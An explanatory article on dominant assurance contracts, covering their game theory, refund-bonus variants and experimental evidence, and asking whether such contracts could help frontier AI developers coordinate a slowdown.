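# Dominant assurance contracts for frontier AI developers: how they would work and why developers might not sign

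## Why would AI developers need a contract to slow down together?

A dominant assurance contract binds its signers only if enough parties sign, and pays them if too few do. Economists designed it to fund public goods. It might also help frontier AI developers (labs), the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, slow down together. In 2026, some labs, including Anthropic (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), said they would slow down if their rivals did, but none has offered to go first and alone.

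"Slow down" could mean several things. Developers might pause the training of new models, or cap the computing power used in a single training run. They might also cap how much of their own research they hand over to AI systems, since automated research could speed up every later model. Or they might leave the pace alone and hold one another to a common standard for testing models before release or guarding them against theft. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds the sharing of safety incidents and near-misses, and treats a pause as something that a breached safety threshold would trigger. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without necessarily stopping, covers a good part of this range.

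Each of these costs the developer that does it. Much of the benefit goes to somebody else.

### Who gets the safety

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help pay for it. A lighthouse, for example, guides every ship that passes. Free riding is enjoying such a benefit while letting others pay for it, like a shipowner who steers by the light but declines to contribute.

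Experimenters study free riding with a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes in general form. The experimenter gives ten people $10 each, triples whatever they put into a common pot, and divides it equally among all ten. Everybody leaves with $30 if they all give everything, and with $10 if nobody gives. But a player who keeps her $10 while the other nine give theirs leaves with $37. Each dollar a player gives returns only 30 cents to her, so keeping the money is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. The outcome in which nobody gives is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, because a player who gave $10 alone would get back only $3.

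The ten players have a collective-action problem. They would all be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Factories on a river have the same problem when they would all prefer clean water but all keep dumping waste.

The safety gained from a slowdown is largely a public good. If one developer's restraint lowers the odds of an AI disaster, its rivals are safer too, and so are people who have never used its products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an extreme case with two firms, in which the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The spillover to people outside the industry is larger still. A big enough accident could also cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, which gives the company a reason to put too little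 weight on that risk.

A developer still keeps some of the benefit of its safety work, though. A reliable product lets it charge more, avoid lawsuits and protect its reputation, so it will invest in some safety even without an agreement. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, makes it a condition of the incentive to free ride that one member's choice has little effect on what the others contribute. That condition fits a million motorists better than a handful of companies that watch one another closely. A small group is also more likely to reach an agreement, if its members can find terms they all accept.

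### The case for a collective-action problem

Many later writers on the subject cite the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI. They begin by arguing that customers, liability law and regulation make companies in most industries careful, but that these forces look weak in AI. In their view, buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, developers may not know either, many of the harms fall on third parties, and regulators struggle to keep up.

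Competition discourages careful development, which takes time and money. Companies lose the most by being careful when being first is worth the most. If one company cuts its safety spending to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. The pharmaceutical industry also prizes speed to market but has not gone this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

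In the paper, cooperating means that developers keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while still competing on everything else, which is much less than a pause. The argument also holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. It may not, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether an AI race will produce a collective-action problem at all.

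### Temptation and doubt

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Their payoffs are in arbitrary units and can represent profit plus the value the company places on avoiding a catastrophe. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **A races** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by slowing and 15 by racing. If B races, A gets −5 by slowing and 0 by racing. Racing is better by 5 either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, and by symmetry B's. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 10 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. The AI race is usually described this way, for example in Axios' *AI labs face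 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026.

In another version of this example, the other numbers stay the same but the developer that races alone gets 6 instead of 15, perhaps because it would be rushing ahead with a system it does not trust.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | −5, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −5 | 0, 0 |

A still prefers to race if B races. But if B slows down, A now prefers to slow down too, because it gets 10 instead of 6. Both slowing down, for 10 each, and both racing, for 0 each, are Nash equilibria, and both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

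Suppose B will slow down with probability p. Slowing is then worth 10p − 5(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 6p, so slowing is better when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. At even odds, A expects 2.5 from slowing and 3 from racing, so a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race. Two companies that want the same outcome can therefore fail to reach it. In the first table, slowing is worth 15p − 5 and racing is worth 15p, so racing is better by 5 even when A is certain that B will slow down.

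In the stag hunt, the obstacle is each side's doubt that the other will slow down, so proof that the other side has done so can be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence between states is a stag hunt, point out that verification only has to make each side confident enough, without changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer is tempted to race even when it knows the other will slow down, so the payoffs have to change. In the first table, a penalty of 6 on a developer that promised to slow down and then raced would remove the temptation by cutting its payoff from 15 to 9.

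In either game, an agreement that takes effect only once both developers have signed removes the −5 payoff from the decision to sign, because neither has to slow down alone. The payoff of 15 remains when each signer later decides whether to keep its word.

Askell and colleagues use the same table with letters in place of numbers, and identify five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (p), a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from restraining oneself alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's restraint, and a worse result when everybody races. The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the table. The change from 15 to 6 reduces the gain from exploiting a rival's restraint.

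### What the size of the risk decides

Which table describes the real developers depends heavily on how dangerous racing is, and several models agree that more danger moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma toward a stag hunt. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries, exactly one of which will build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Let G be the difference between the prizes for coming first and second, and let x be the chance that a country which does not accelerate still wins against one that does. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × G, or 30 if G is 100 and x is 20%. The countries are then in a prisoner's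 dilemma if c is 20, but in a game with the two equilibria of a stag hunt if c is 40. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is always better, because the danger is already there.

The 2026 forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gets a similar result with a simpler model. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster is worth −D, and the outcome if nobody builds is worth zero. A developer that builds alone, with a probability q of disaster, has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

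Tables like these treat the race as a single choice. Askell and colleagues think this makes them too pessimistic, because companies that interact repeatedly can respond to a betrayal. Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that adjust their speed at every moment, see each other's progress and care only about profit. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high, even without a contract or government involvement. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms' incentives don't determine which one they reach. A contract is most naturally suited to that middle range, where it can move the firms from racing to pacing, which they can then sustain. At low risk, it would have to work against each firm's interest for as long as it lasted. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys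 them, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Coordination is easier if all developers have the same estimate of the danger, and Abraham and colleagues assume that they do. Actual developers disagree. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

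Disagreement about the risk can prevent an agreement that might have been possible if the developers had shared either estimate. Suppose that racing alone brings 15 if nothing goes wrong and −30 in a disaster, and the other payoffs in the table stay the same. A developer that puts the risk at 20% values racing alone at 6 and sees a stag hunt. A developer that puts it at 5% values racing alone at 12.75, which is more than the 10 it would get from slowing down together, and sees a prisoner's dilemma. One confident developer is enough to make both race, because it will race whatever the other does. The cautious one knows this and races too, since it gets 0 if both race and −5 if it slows down alone. Askell and colleagues describe the same mechanism without numbers. In their account, the less cautious company sees little to lose by exploiting others' restraint, so the more cautious one stops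 expecting others to return its own restraint.

A developer may also think the risk of disaster is so small that developers would lose by slowing down together. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The payoffs are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13%. Below that, both players do better by racing, and a developer who believes it is in that position would see no collective-action problem for a contract to solve.

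Labs can also disagree about whose racing is dangerous. Felstead suggests that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab can agree that the race is dangerous and still think it reckless to slow down, because that would let a competitor it trusts less take the lead.

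## How does a dominant assurance contract work?

A dominant assurance contract is an assurance contract that also pays signers a failure bonus if too few people sign. An ordinary assurance contract lapses if it falls short of its threshold, which can be a number of signers or a sum of pledges, and everyone keeps their money. On crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

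### What the ordinary contract leaves unsolved

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) begins with a town that must raise a dike to six feet before a river floods, where building it any lower would be wasted effort. The table gives one resident's payoffs, in arbitrary units, under three arrangements.

| | Others refuse, she helps | Others refuse, she refuses | Others help, she helps | Others help, she refuses |
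|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| **Work starts only if enough people sign** | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| **Work starts only if everyone signs** | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a contract, she is in a prisoner's dilemma. She has reason to refuse both because her work might be wasted on a dike that won't hold and because she might stay dry without helping.

Suppose the mayor promises that work will start only if enough residents sign up to finish the dike. Nobody can waste effort on an unfinished dike any more, so the −100 payoff becomes 0. Residents are still tempted to let the others build, because doing so gets them 950 instead of 900. If the mayor requires every resident to sign, that temptation disappears, because a single refusal keeps the work from starting.

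Everyone signing is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is nobody signing. A resident who expects someone else to refuse gets 0 whether she signs or not, so she has no reason to sign. Tabarrok counts every combination of signers and refusers as an equilibrium, which makes more than 33 million in a town of 25, and the town floods in all of them except the one where everyone signs. His count is slightly too high, because a lone refuser would gain by signing, which rules out 25 of the combinations.

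The problem gets worse if signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. A resident who expects failure then has a reason to stay home, and the only equilibria that remain are that everybody signs or nobody does. Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) that Kickstarter backers can face the same problem. If two backers each expect the other not to contribute, neither does, and so both expectations prove correct.

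*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studies neighbours who can each offer any amount toward a streetlight and get it back if the total falls short. The game generalizes one from Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984). In one of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, put into dollars, the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours. Any split of the cost in which neither pays more than $60 is an equilibrium. Both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a neighbour acting alone would have to pay $100 for a light worth $60 to her.

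Bagnoli and Lipman consider that second outcome implausible. Neither neighbour should offer more than $60, because doing so can only lead to a loss. Each can then work out that an offer below $40 will never get the light built, while a somewhat larger one might, and that she gets her money back if it doesn't. When both reason this way, they rule out the equilibrium in which they give nothing.

If they are right, an ordinary assurance contract is already enough. But their argument depends on each neighbour knowing what the light is worth to the other, and on both choosing the harmless option when they expect it to make no difference. Crowdfunding gives some reason for doubt. *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence* (Lattimer and Zubrickas, 2023) reports Kickstarter's own figures from June 2023, when the success rate was 40% and nearly half of all campaigns had raised less than a fifth of their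 target. Some of those projects surely deserved to fail, but others may have failed because potential backers saw no sign that anyone else would pay.

### Adding the failure bonus

In Tabarrok's contract, a sponsor makes the same offer to each of N people, with a threshold K, a price S and a failure bonus F. If K or more people sign, each signer pays S, and the sponsor spends C to produce a good worth V to each of the N people, including those who refused. If fewer than K sign, the signers pay nothing and the sponsor pays each of them F.

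What a person gets depends on how many of the others sign.

| Number of others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than K − 1** | F | 0 |
| **Exactly K − 1** | V − S | 0 |
| **K or more** | V − S | V |

Suppose the contract needs K signers to take effect. If fewer than K − 1 others sign, the contract fails whatever a potential signer does, so she may as well sign and collect the bonus. If exactly K − 1 others sign, her signature decides whether the good is provided. If K or more others sign, she gets the good anyway and only has to decide whether to pay for it.

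Suppose the sponsor requires everyone to sign, so K equals N. There are only N − 1 other people, so the case in the bottom row can't happen. Signing is better in the other two rows as long as F is above 0 and V is above S. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, and everyone signs.

Requiring everyone to sign prevents free riding, because nobody can get the good without signing. The bonus gives someone who expects the contract to fail a reason to sign. Without it, the top row would be 0 for both signing and refusing. Signing would still never be worse than refusing, which is the kind of advantage Bagnoli and Lipman rely on, but someone who expected failure would gain nothing by signing. In theory, a bonus of one cent is enough to change that. If signing itself has a cost, the bonus has to be larger than the cost.

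In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, Tabarrok gives an example with ten people. The good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of them. The sponsor asks each person for $80, requires all ten to sign, and promises $5 to every signer if anyone refuses. Each person is better off signing whatever the others do, because refusing gets her nothing. If she signs and at least one other person refuses, she collects $5. If all ten sign, she pays $80 for a good worth $100 and gains $20.

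Tabarrok offers the example as an answer to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand could not. Each of the two knows that failing to do his part means "the abandoning of the whole project". Among a thousand, each person tries to leave the work to the rest. A unanimity threshold puts all thousand in the same position as the two neighbours.

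### Why the sponsor expects to keep the bonus

If all ten people sign, the contract succeeds and the sponsor doesn't pay the $5 bonus. The bonus gives people a reason to sign even if they expect the contract to fail. Tabarrok compares it to a guarantee on bank deposits. Depositors who trust the guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, so there is no bank run and the guarantor pays nothing.

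Signers have to believe that the sponsor will pay the bonus if the contract fails, even though it would then rather keep its money. Tabarrok assumes that signers can enforce the contract, and points out that lotteries pay prizes after selling the tickets. He also notes that a very small bonus limits the sponsor's risk if someone refuses by mistake. In the ten-person example, the sponsor can lose at most $45 in bonuses, when nine people sign and one doesn't.

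At $80 a head, the sponsor collects the $800 that the good costs and makes no profit. But it could charge as much as $99 and people would still sign, because each would gain $1. It would then collect $990 and keep $190. In general, its profit can approach VN − C, the total value of the good minus its cost. This is positive whenever the good is worth more than it costs, so a sponsor interested only in profit would offer contracts for such goods and no others.

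Such a sponsor would also require everyone to sign. If it required only nine signers, the most it could collect would fall from just under $1,000 to just under $900. Tabarrok's strongest claim, that his contract has a single equilibrium and always produces the good, applies to this profit-maximizing threshold, not to every K.

At a price of $99, the sponsor keeps almost all the gains. Tabarrok expects competition to lower the price, since offering a contract is cheap and rival sponsors could undercut one another until the price fell to C/N, which is $80 in the example. Even then, the ten people would need to coordinate a little to choose one sponsor.

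### Thresholds below unanimity

If a contract requires everyone to sign, any one person can block it. A commenter on the forum post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* would not want to rely on a contract like this to stop an asteroid, because somebody would refuse to pay for an obscure reason, such as worshipping the asteroid as a god. A sponsor with this worry could set K below N.

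The bottom row of the payoff table then becomes possible. If K or more others sign, a person gets V by refusing and V − S by signing, so signing is no longer dominant. Everyone signing isn't an equilibrium either, because any one signer could drop out, save S and still enjoy the good.

An outcome with too few signers isn't an equilibrium either. If fewer than K − 1 people sign, anyone who refused could have gained F by signing, and if exactly K − 1 sign, anyone who refused could have gained V − S. If nobody randomizes, the only equilibria are those with exactly K signers, and the sponsor produces the good in all of them. At an event recorded in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok described people signing up for the bonus until somebody takes the contract over the threshold. This depends on the price S being below V. If S were higher than V, nobody would want to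 be the signer who made the contract succeed, so it would stop at K − 1 signers and the sponsor would have to pay all of them.

Tabarrok's claim for K below N is therefore weaker than his claim for unanimity. An expectation of failure still can't be self-fulfilling, because a person who expects failure wants to sign. But N − K people get the good for free, and the contract doesn't determine who they are.

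That can be a serious problem. Suppose the sponsor in the ten-person example needs only nine signers and raises the price to $89 to cover its costs. Nine people then gain $11 each, and the tenth, who doesn't sign, gains $100. There are ten such equilibria, one for each person who might stay out, and each person prefers the one in which they don't sign.

If the ten can't agree on who will refuse, they might all sign with the same probability. This is an equilibrium only if signing and refusing have the same expected payoff. Signing brings $11 if at least eight of the other nine sign and $5 otherwise. Refusing brings $100 if all nine others sign and nothing otherwise. The expected payoffs are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 74%. The contract then succeeds about 22% of the time. Each person gets a little under $7 on average, compared with $20 under unanimity at a price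 of $80. The sponsor loses about $22 on average.

Tabarrok mentions that when K is below N there is also an equilibrium in which players randomize, but he sets it aside because a profit-maximizing sponsor would not choose such a threshold. That equilibrium matters more to a sponsor who has another reason to want a lower threshold, such as an AI developer that will never sign. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas acknowledge in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021) that failure bonuses can't fully solve the problem of coordinating on one of several good equilibria.

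If the sponsor can keep refusers from using the good, as the owner of a bridge can, V in the bottom row becomes 0. Free riding then disappears, and signing is dominant whatever K is.

### When people value the good differently

Everyone in these examples values the good equally, and the sponsor knows how much. Suppose instead that nine of the ten people value it at $100 and the tenth at $50. The good is still worth producing, since its total value is $950 and it costs $800. But if the sponsor requires all ten to sign at $80 each, the tenth person will refuse because the good is worth only $50 to her, and the sponsor will have to pay the other nine a total of $45. A unanimity contract with a single price fails if even one person values the good at less than that price.

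Tabarrok also analyses a version in which each person knows only her own value, although everyone knows how values are distributed in the group. People then follow a cutoff rule, signing if the good is worth at least a certain amount to them and refusing if it isn't. Let a be the probability that the contract succeeds if a given person signs, and r the probability that it succeeds if she refuses. Signing is worth a(V − S) + (1 − a)F to her and refusing is worth rV. For a person exactly at the cutoff these are equal, which gives

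(a − r) × cutoff = a × S − (1 − a) × F.

The difference a − r is the probability that exactly K − 1 others sign, in which case her signature decides the outcome. The left side is therefore the value she can expect her signature to add. The right side is the price she can expect to pay, minus the bonus she can expect to receive. A higher price raises the cutoff, which discourages people from signing, and a higher bonus lowers it.

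In an example with three neighbours, each values a good at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The sponsor needs two signers, and each signer pays $40 if the contract succeeds or receives a $20 bonus if it fails. The cutoff for signing is then $50, so each neighbour has an even chance of signing. For a neighbour who values the good at exactly $50, the contract has a 75% chance of success if she signs and a 25% chance if she refuses. Signing is worth 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $20, or $12.50, and refusing is worth the same amount, 0.25 × $50.

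In this version, signing is no longer a dominant strategy, and the sponsor can't expect to keep the bonus. The contract with the three neighbours succeeds only half the time, and three times in eight it fails with one signer, who collects $20. Tabarrok finds the same 50% chance of success for any odd number of people whose values are spread evenly in this way, if the good costs nothing to produce and the sponsor maximizes its profit. People can therefore go without a good that they all want and that costs nothing to produce, because the sponsor can't tell who would pay more and sets its terms to maximize profit. Success is more likely when people's values are closer together, because the sponsor can then require more people to sign without much risk that one of them will refuse.

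A sponsor that offers a bonus doesn't have to accept a lower average income, because it can charge a higher price. Lattimer and Zubrickas prove that for any ordinary assurance contract there is one with a bonus that brings in the same expected revenue. In the example of the three neighbours, a contract with no bonus and a price of $33.33 has the same cutoff of $50 as the contract with a $20 bonus and a price of $40. The sponsor takes in $37.50 on average from either. Without the bonus, however, nobody signing is also an equilibrium. The bonus eliminates that equilibrium, but the sponsor will lose money on some of its contracts.

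### A bonus in proportion to the contribution

A single price is awkward when people value the good differently. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, instead lets people choose how much to contribute and pays larger bonuses to those who offer more. The sponsor announces a target T and a bonus pool B. If the contributions reach the target, it produces the good. If they don't, contributors get their money back and divide the pool in proportion to what they offered. Someone who values the good at v and offers x, when all the offers add up to X, gets

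- v − x if X is at least T, and
- (x/X) × B if X is less than T.

The total can't settle below the target, because people could then increase their share of the pool by offering more. It can't settle above the target either, because someone could offer less and still get the good. This leaves totals of exactly T. A contributor could still make the project fail by cutting her offer by a cent, which would earn her a bonus of about (x/T) × B. She has no reason to do this if v − x is at least as large, or in other words if

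x ≤ v × T/(T + B).

Since the offers add up to T, this can hold for everyone only if B is at most the good's total value minus T. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) restates the result and adds that a larger pool leaves no equilibrium in which people choose definite amounts. At least one contributor would always prefer the bonus to the good.

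In the original ten-person example, the total value is $1,000 and the target is $800, so the pool can be at most $200. The larger the pool, the more equally people have to divide the cost. A pool of $50 limits each contribution to about $94, which still allows many divisions, including one where nine people pay about $89 each and the tenth pays nothing. With a pool above $100, all ten have to pay something, because nine people paying the limit would not reach $800. With a pool of $200, the limit is $80, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay $80. A large enough pool therefore prevents free riding without a rule that everyone has to sign.

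Zubrickas's version also works when the tenth person values the good at $50. The total value is then $950, so the largest possible pool is $150. With a pool of that size, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute about 84% of what the good is worth to them, which is $84 from each of the other nine and $42 from the tenth. Economists call these contributions Lindahl prices because each person's share of the cost matches her share of the benefit.

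To choose this pool, the sponsor has to know the good's total value to the group, but not its value to each person. The equilibrium disappears if the pool is too large, and some people may be able to free ride if it is too small.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no decentralized price system could determine the right amount of a public good to produce, because people gain by understating what the good is worth to them. Tabarrok calls failure bonuses a challenge to that conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). He was more cautious in his 1998 paper, which distinguished the problem of getting people to contribute from the problem of finding out what they want. The paper concentrated on the first problem, so he limited it to goods whose best size is fairly obvious, such as a dike that has to be six feet high.

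Tabarrok and Zubrickas both assume that people decide at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, but on a crowdfunding site people can watch the total grow. According to *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019), if the bonus is the same for early and late contributors, they have a reason to wait until just before the deadline, hoping others will reach the target without them, and projects can fail as a result. One remedy, which Cason and colleagues have tested in the laboratory, is to pay the bonus only to early contributors.

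## What have experiments and later theory shown about the bonus?

In laboratory experiments, a failure bonus usually makes a group more likely to reach its threshold. Many contracts still fail, and the sponsor then has to pay the bonus, which in theory it would have kept.

### Crowdfunding in the laboratory

The refund in an ordinary assurance contract may not help much by itself. Jacobson and Spraggon's *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that people gave only slightly more when they would automatically get their money back after a failure than when they would lose it.

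Early evidence for adding a bonus was mixed. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) paid bonuses in proportion to what people had offered. Their subjects responded to the bonus roughly as theory predicts, but with systematic errors that fit a model where people make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less money. In *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) see no strong evidence in Cason and Zubrickas's experiment that the bonus generally works better than a plain refund.

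The bonus did better when people could watch total contributions grow and choose among several projects. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) found that in this setting the bonus substantially raised the success rate, and that the gains exceeded its cost.

The 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues tested a bonus for early contributors, using a similar setting and some of the same data. The participants were 280 Purdue undergraduates in groups of ten. A group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, which was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each member. Only that member knew the amount. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group as a whole, so all of them were worth funding. Members saw each contribution as it arrived and could give as often as they liked, but they couldn't take money back. Two projects with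 different bonus rules were always open at once.

The table gives the results, with amounts in experimental dollars. The last two rows are hypothetical cases in which the project costs the sponsor less than the 300 target and the sponsor keeps the money left over.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus at any time | 20% bonus in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaigns that succeeded** | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
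| **Average shortfall in failed campaigns** | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| **Average bonuses paid per campaign** | 0 | 21 | 13 |
| **Sponsor's average return if the project costs 273** | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| **Sponsor's average return if the project costs 250** | 25 | 17 | 32 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The shortfalls also fit the theory that a bonus keeps expectations of failure from becoming self-fulfilling. Without a bonus, failed campaigns tended to miss by a wide margin, and 22% of the members gave nothing to them, compared with 8% with either bonus.

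A third or more of the campaigns with a bonus still failed, seemingly in large part because members waited to contribute. When the bonus was available throughout, 206 of the 220 campaigns reached a point where one member could have profitably paid the rest alone. Half of those got there with ten seconds or less to go, and each member could still hope that somebody else would pay. Restricting the bonus to the first minute brought the median time for reaching that point forward from 110 seconds to 58. Success rates also fell over successive rounds under every rule, because members learned to hold back until the final seconds.

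Cason and colleagues conclude that a bonus can pay for itself, but the bonus available throughout the campaign left the sponsor with less money than offering no bonus. The early bonus did better, but at a project cost of 273 its advantage over no bonus was about 1 experimental dollar, well within the margin of error. With a smaller early bonus of 10%, only 49% of campaigns succeeded.

### Bird habitat and land sales

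Li and colleagues tested a fixed bonus in groups of five to seven. They had in mind a scheme that pays farmers to delay cutting their hay so that bobolinks, a declining songbird, can nest in it. A group could fund up to six units of a good, each at a cost of 10 per member. The first unit was worth between 15 and 25 to each member, and later units were worth less. If the group failed to fund a unit, the bonus went to everyone who had offered at least that amount.

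Without a bonus, groups funded the first unit 80% of the time, the second 53% and the third 13%. A bonus of 14 on those three units raised the figures to 95%, 77% and 45%. The efficient number of units was five or six. No group funded six, and even under the best bonus scheme, groups funded the fifth only 5% of the time.

*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020), an earlier account of the same experiment, suggests that the bonus worked partly as a hint about how much to give. When the bonus was 14, 35% of offers were exactly 14, and when it was 10, 47% were exactly 10. The lower bonus made no significant difference on the first two units, where most members could have afforded to give more than 10.

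Contributors gained from every bonus scheme. Out of a possible total gain of 100, they received 39 without a bonus and up to 70 with one. The sponsor earned less under every scheme than it did without a bonus, and it ran a deficit under all but one.

In the most recent experiment, people gave something up rather than paying for something they wanted, as they had in the earlier ones. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a test by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas of the holdout problem, which arises when a buyer needs several neighbouring plots and each owner has a reason to be the last to sell. An owner who refused could earn more than the sellers if the deal went through, so each preferred that the others sell. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled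 how often enough owners agreed for the deal to go through.

This experiment is the most relevant to a contract that can take effect without every party signing, where the parties that stay out do best. In theory, the bonus removes the equilibrium in which everybody refuses, but the owners still have to guess who will hold out. The experiment suggests that the bonus helps even when they have to guess.

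### A campaign with real donors

Few real campaigns have offered a failure bonus. There has been at least one trial, although according to the forum post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, nobody uses these contracts at all. Liu and colleagues ran the trial in Rhode Island in the spring of 2014. They wrote to 2,000 addresses asking for money to protect a ten-acre hayfield for bobolinks for a year, which would cost around $5,000. Every letter promised a refund if the campaign fell short, and some also promised a bonus of $20 or $40 in that case to anyone who gave at least a stated minimum.

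About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable. Of the 1,517 households that received one, 66 gave a total of $4,377. More than 40% of that came from people who had supported the project before.

| Suggested minimum gift | Failure bonus | Households that gave | Average gift per household, counting those that gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$40** | None | 5% | $3.26 |
| **$40** | $20 | 6% | $4.05 |
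| **$40** | $40 | 5% | $3.05 |
| **$60** | None | 3% | $3.11 |
| **$60** | $40 | 2% | $1.02 |

These figures show no clear effect of the bonus. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in participation and consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. A more elaborate statistical model gave some encouraging results, such as larger gifts from previous donors who were offered $40, and some discouraging ones. In an earlier paper on the trial, *Using Assurance Contract to Encourage Private Provision of Ecosystem Services* (2015), Liu and Swallow found some evidence that the bonus made online donations more likely.

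The mailed offer puzzled some recipients, since a charity rarely promises to pay its donors if it fails. Liu and colleagues suggest presenting the bonus as a patron's thank-you for trying. They also had to budget for the worst case, in which 124 people gave $40 each. The $4,960 raised would have fallen just short of the cost, and they would have owed another $4,960 in bonuses.

### What the sponsor has to guess

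Unlike any real sponsor, the laboratory experimenters chose what the good was worth to each person, or at least the range, so they could set the target and the bonus to match. Cason and colleagues, for example, set their target at half of the average total value. In Rhode Island, the best available guide to what a household would pay was whether it had given before.

A sponsor that overestimates what people will pay asks for too much and then owes them bonuses, while one that guesses too low may not cover its costs. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* expects pricing to be very hard and worries that sponsors will stop offering contracts after losing money on enough of them.

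Even a sponsor that knows how values are spread across a group, though not who holds which, can collect surprisingly little from a large one. By Tabarrok's formula for the cutoff, what the sponsor can expect to collect from each signer, after bonuses, equals the cutoff times a − r, the probability that one person's signature decides the outcome. Its expected income is therefore

expected number of signers × cutoff × (a − r).

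If values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the good costs nothing to produce, the sponsor does best with a cutoff of $50 and a threshold of just over half the group. It can then expect about half of the N people to sign, and its profit is about $20 × √N. In Tabarrok's 1998 paper, the sponsor's profit grows in proportion to N, which would be true if a − r stayed the same as the group grew. But a − r shrinks, because one signature is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. For it to be decisive, the others must split exactly in half, like 100 coin tosses that come up heads exactly 50 times. The chance of that is about 8% with 100 tosses and 4% with 400. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so multiplying it by N gives a profit that grows in proportion to √N.

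| People in the group | Chance that one signature decides | Sponsor's expected profit | Average total value of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 50% | $37.50 | $150 |
| **101** | 8% | $201 | $5,050 |
| **401** | 4% | $400 | $20,050 |
| **10,001** | 0.8% | $1,995 | $500,050 |

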